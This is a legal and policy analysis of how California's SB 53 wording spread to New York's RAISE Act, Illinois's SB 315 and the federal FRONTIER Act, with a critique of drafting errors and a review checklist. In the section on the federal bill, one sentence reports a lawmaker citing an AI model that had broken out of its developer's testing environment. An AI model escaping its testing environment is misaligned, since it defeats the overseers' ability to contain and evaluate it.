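California passed its frontier AI law after a veto, an expert study and a long negotiation. New York and Illinois then adopted most of the wording, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reused much of it. The table shows the main changes at each step.

| Step | Kept | Cut | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 to SB 53 (California, September 2025) | 10^26 threshold, whistleblower protections, plan for a public computing cluster | Shutdown capability, release ban, audits, training-cost test | Published frameworks, revenue test, summaries of internal risks |
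| SB 53 to the amended RAISE Act (New York, March 2026) | Definitions, frameworks, transparency reports | Whistleblower protections | 72-hour incident reports, a new office, disclosure statements |
| State laws to SB 315 (Illinois, July 2026) | Nearly all the definitions, 72-hour reports, disclosure statements | New York's power to write further rules | Yearly compliance audits |
| State laws to the FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | List of framework subjects, compliance audits, disclosure statements | Whistleblower protections, the injury condition for stolen weights | Spending test, IVOs, emergency orders, a ban on state duties |

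### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers planned to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the law's scope. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024. After late amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

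In his veto message, Governor Newsom called for a solution based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

SB 53 follows much of the group's June 2025 report, particularly on transparency and incident reporting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes two departures. The group emphasized independent evaluation, but legislators removed an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030. The group also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a risky model, but legislators kept a revenue test and raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

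In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organization that promotes it. SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labor unions, civil society groups and Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

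Anthropic argued in its letter of support that the bill would formalize what leading labs, including Anthropic, already did, and keep competition from pushing them to do less. The second point is a real benefit. The first also explains why Anthropic could support the bill without having to change much of what it did.

### New York and Illinois

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's original RAISE Act. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call the amendment that aligned it with California's law a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's law while calling for a federal one. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Bores's run for Congress.

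Bores and Gounardes took one phrase in their New York bill from California's SB 1047, which would have started a 72-hour reporting period when a developer learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. The phrase survived the amendment and now appears in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, but not in California's own law.

In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored SB 315. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the House passed it unanimously and five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Secure AI, one of the groups behind SB 53, also took part in adapting it for Illinois, where its policy director, Scott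 Wisor, helped shape SB 315.

Didech had also introduced HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. Another Illinois bill with the same title kept most of the definitions from California's text but made large changes elsewhere. It would have added child-safety duties for large chatbot providers, banned the use or release of models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and required reports of stolen weights even if nobody was hurt.

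SB 315 has none of those three features. In particular, it keeps California's injury condition for stolen weights. Legislators in New York and Illinois copied this concession to SB 53's opponents along with the rest of the definition, although they were negotiating with different people.

### The federal version

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican sponsors (Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) and three Democratic sponsors (Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam). In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Franklin praised the decision to tie coverage to spending on AI, which would spare smaller companies. Houchin pointed to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Subramanyam called the bill imperfect but wanted one that could pass in this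 Congress.

The June discussion draft had met more resistance. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats opposed it within hours of its release, and that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it too. The July bill narrowed the ban on state laws and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but dropped the draft's whistleblower protections.

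OpenAI supported parts of the federal bill, but not all of it, on 15 September 2026. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, announced the position at a roundtable with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessments. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own.

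The federal audit clause, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, closely follows the one in Illinois's SB 315, as published by the Illinois General Assembly. It even repeats a provision that achieves nothing, giving officials access, on request, to a redacted audit report that the developer must publish anyway.

The registration clause has a similar leftover. Illinois bars an unregistered large developer from operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". The federal drafters removed "in this State" but kept "in whole or in part", which now seems to refer to operating part of a model. This probably does little harm, but a company that runs one component of a model for a partner could spend time arguing about what the phrase means.

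### Model bills written for reuse

The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm, leaves blanks for the name of the state, the compute threshold and the number of days before the act takes effect, because the institute did not know which legislature would use it. The act takes its definitions of critical infrastructure and higher education from federal statutes, which are the same in every state, and ends with a severability clause.

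The ARCH Act is also easy to reuse because it needs no new agency. Courts already hear injury claims, and every state has an attorney general. The institute's companion bill on product liability relies even more on existing institutions, since it keeps each state's own tests for defects. That makes it easy to insert into a state's law, but the same injury could lead to different results in two states that enacted it.

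The Responsible AI Act is much harder to adapt. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes this federal proposal, which includes permits based on private audits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The organization invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of it and supplied a cost estimate and a section-by-section explanation. A legislature could probably adopt the liability rules alone, but the permit system needs the office to issue permits.

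No legislature has enacted any of these three bills. The FRONTIER Act, like the Responsible AI Act, includes a dedicated office and emergency powers, but similar ideas do not show that anyone copied the text. The most widely copied text in this field is SB 53, an enacted statute. Legislators could see that, unlike any model bill, it had a governor's signature and the support of at least one major developer.

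Evidence from other fields suggests that copied model bills pass fairly often. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million bills with known model legislation. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models over eight years, of which more than 2,100, or about 21 percent, became law. States enacted about 12 percent of the AI bills introduced in 2025, according to the trade association CCIA. This difference does not show that copying helps a bill to pass, because the figures cover different subjects and years, and because organizations that write model bills often lobby for them and may choose sympathetic legislatures. The software would have missed bills whose sponsors had rewritten the model in their own words.

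### What the errors could cost

Because of the mistaken reference to "subsection (l)", the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer, read literally, has no compute specification to apply. Nearly every duty in the bill depends on that definition. If the government sought $100 million from a company that went 100 days without a framework, the company could ask the court to dismiss the case by arguing that no one can meet the definition.

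It would probably lose. The bill cites its numbered definitions by the letters k, l, o, p, t and v, and in every case the definition with the corresponding number (11, 12, 15, 16, 20 or 22) fits the context. American courts correct obvious clerical errors. In 1993, for example, the Supreme Court disregarded misplaced quotation marks that seemed to show Congress had repealed a banking law. Both sides would still pay legal fees and perhaps face months of delay. The error would be more dangerous in a prosecution for violating an emergency order, because courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

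The definition of "affiliate" leaves out direct control, which is a more serious problem because the law is still workable when read literally. Suppose a conglomerate with $100 billion in revenue directly owns a lab that has $20 million in revenue and spends $6 billion on AI. If the parent counts as an affiliate, the lab is a large frontier developer and needs a framework, an audit and registration; otherwise, it needs none of them. A year without a framework could cost up to $365 million, so the lab would have a strong reason to litigate.

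Copying makes this omission harder to correct. The government would call it a drafting error, but the lab would reply that the drafters had the broader state definitions in front of them and chose to narrow them. Courts treat changes from an earlier text as evidence of intent, so drafters who copy most of a sentence need to be careful about the words they leave out.

The ARCH Act uses the term "high-capability AI model" seven times without defining it. The term, probably left over from an earlier draft, matters most in the five-year rule on published weights. A court could treat it as a synonym for "frontier AI model", which the act does define, but courts often presume that different terms have different meanings. In the nerve agent example, a developer that had published its model's weights more than five years earlier would claim the protection of the time limit. The victims' families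 could answer that the limit applies only to "high-capability" models and that nobody can show the model was one. With $1.5 billion at stake, both sides would pay experts to argue about what the term means.

Another error in the ARCH Act probably arose when the drafters replaced "system" with "model" throughout the text. The federal definition of critical infrastructure refers to "systems and assets", but the act's definition of catastrophic harm includes a significant disruption of critical infrastructure or of "any model or asset" whose disruption would be debilitating to the state's security, economy, health or safety. As a result, if a fault in a popular AI model takes it offline for three days and stops much of a state's business, the developer could be strictly liable for the outage. The attorney general could also seek penalties without the usual limit of $5 million per violation.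 Restoring "system" would remove the explicit reference to models, though a court might still count an AI model as a system.

The table lists some smaller errors.

| Text | Error | Argument it allows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, transparency reports | "Summaries" must be machine-readable, but the subsection no longer requires any summaries | Nothing has to be machine-readable | A court would probably apply the rule to the risk information |
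| FRONTIER Act, thresholds | The Under Secretary must consider the effect on companies "subject to sections 5 and 6", but most duties are in sections 4 and 5 | A new threshold is invalid because the Under Secretary considered the wrong companies | Weak, but it could delay the rule |
| SB 315, internal risk summaries | The drafters added "and agreed upon by the Agency" to the end of California's sentence, after "written updates, as appropriate" | The agency must agree to the updates but not to the schedule | Unclear |
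| ARCH Act, lawsuits | Victims may sue over "a violation of §5", but section 5 creates liability without forbidding anything | There was no violation, so nobody can sue | Victims would probably win, but civil penalties are less certain |

### Uniformity or correction?

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as sharing one "core regulatory template", while Skadden sees the Illinois law as adding to a patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, because a developer can use one set of definitions to decide whether it is covered but must then follow different deadlines, send reports to different offices and, in Illinois, hire an auditor.

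Shared wording saves legislators time and makes compliance cheaper. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel", according to Dougherty. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market. On those figures, a gap in the shared text is close to a national gap, and closing it would take three amendments. Copying also gives legislators less evidence about what works. If none of the three states requires reports of thefts in which nobody is hurt, they won't learn how useful those reports would have been.

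Even identical wording may come to mean different things in different states. When a legislature copies another state's law, courts often presume that it also accepts the interpretations that state's courts have already given the law. But New York and Illinois copied SB 53 before California's courts had built up any body of interpretation, so judges in Albany and Chicago could disagree about what "loss of control" means. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for all the states, addresses this problem with a standard clause directing courts to consider the need for uniformity. Legislators who copy SB 53 could add a similar clause.

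The best compromise is to keep the shared definitions of who is covered and correct defects where a company can comply with both versions. If one state removes the injury condition, a developer sends that state more reports and changes nothing elsewhere. Changing the compute formula would be more disruptive, since a company might be a frontier developer in one state but not another. Illinois roughly followed this approach when it added audits and kept the thresholds.

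### Checking a draft

A legislator's staff can find most errors of this kind in a few days, preferably with help from someone who did not write the draft. The order of the steps matters because an undefined term or a broken reference can make the later steps unreliable.

1. Trace every defined term. List the definitions, search for each use, and then search for terms that look defined but are not. In the ARCH Act, this would turn up "high-capability AI model" and also a missing definition, since the numbering goes from (3) to (5). Check borrowed phrases against their source, especially after a search-and-replace.

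2. Follow every cross-reference and date to the clause it depends on, and repeat this after each amendment. In the engrossed text of SB 315, the duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028, but the duty to publish transparency reports has no separate start date. Latham & Watkins give the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. For a year, large developers may therefore have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Most will already have one because of California's law, but a drafter should not rely on that.

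3. Run edge cases. Try a company just above and just below each threshold, a lab with a direct parent, and a report that falls due before the office exists. Then compare the results with the sponsors' own explanation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarizes the FRONTIER Act's casualty threshold as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, but the text requires more than 50, so an attack that kills exactly 50 people meets only the summary's version. The summary also describes large developers reporting catastrophic risk from their models, "including internal use". The text requires regular summaries only of risk from internal use.

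4. Find the agency and the money. Another state may have no obvious equivalent of the offices that California and New York chose. The FRONTIER Act gives a new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of regulations and open two reporting channels, but authorizes no funding beyond a registration fee. If hiring takes six months, the deadlines will pass before most of the staff arrive. SB 53 handles one such cost openly by making work on its public computing cluster begin only "upon appropriation", but a state that copies those words gets no cluster until its own legislature votes the money.

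5. Check for conflicts with existing law. The ARCH Act declares frontier development abnormally dangerous under "the common law of this State". That would fit badly in Louisiana, whose private law is based on a civil code, and an article of that code limits "ultrahazardous activity" to pile driving and blasting with explosives. The act also overrides contracts that require arbitration. Federal law protects most arbitration agreements, and in 2012 the Supreme Court rejected a West Virginia rule that exempted injury and death claims against nursing homes. A victim who had accepted a chatbot's terms of service might therefore have to arbitrate, while a bystander who had never used it could still go to court. If a court struck down the arbitration clause, the severability clause should save the rest of the act, but the drafter should find the conflict before a developer's lawyers do.
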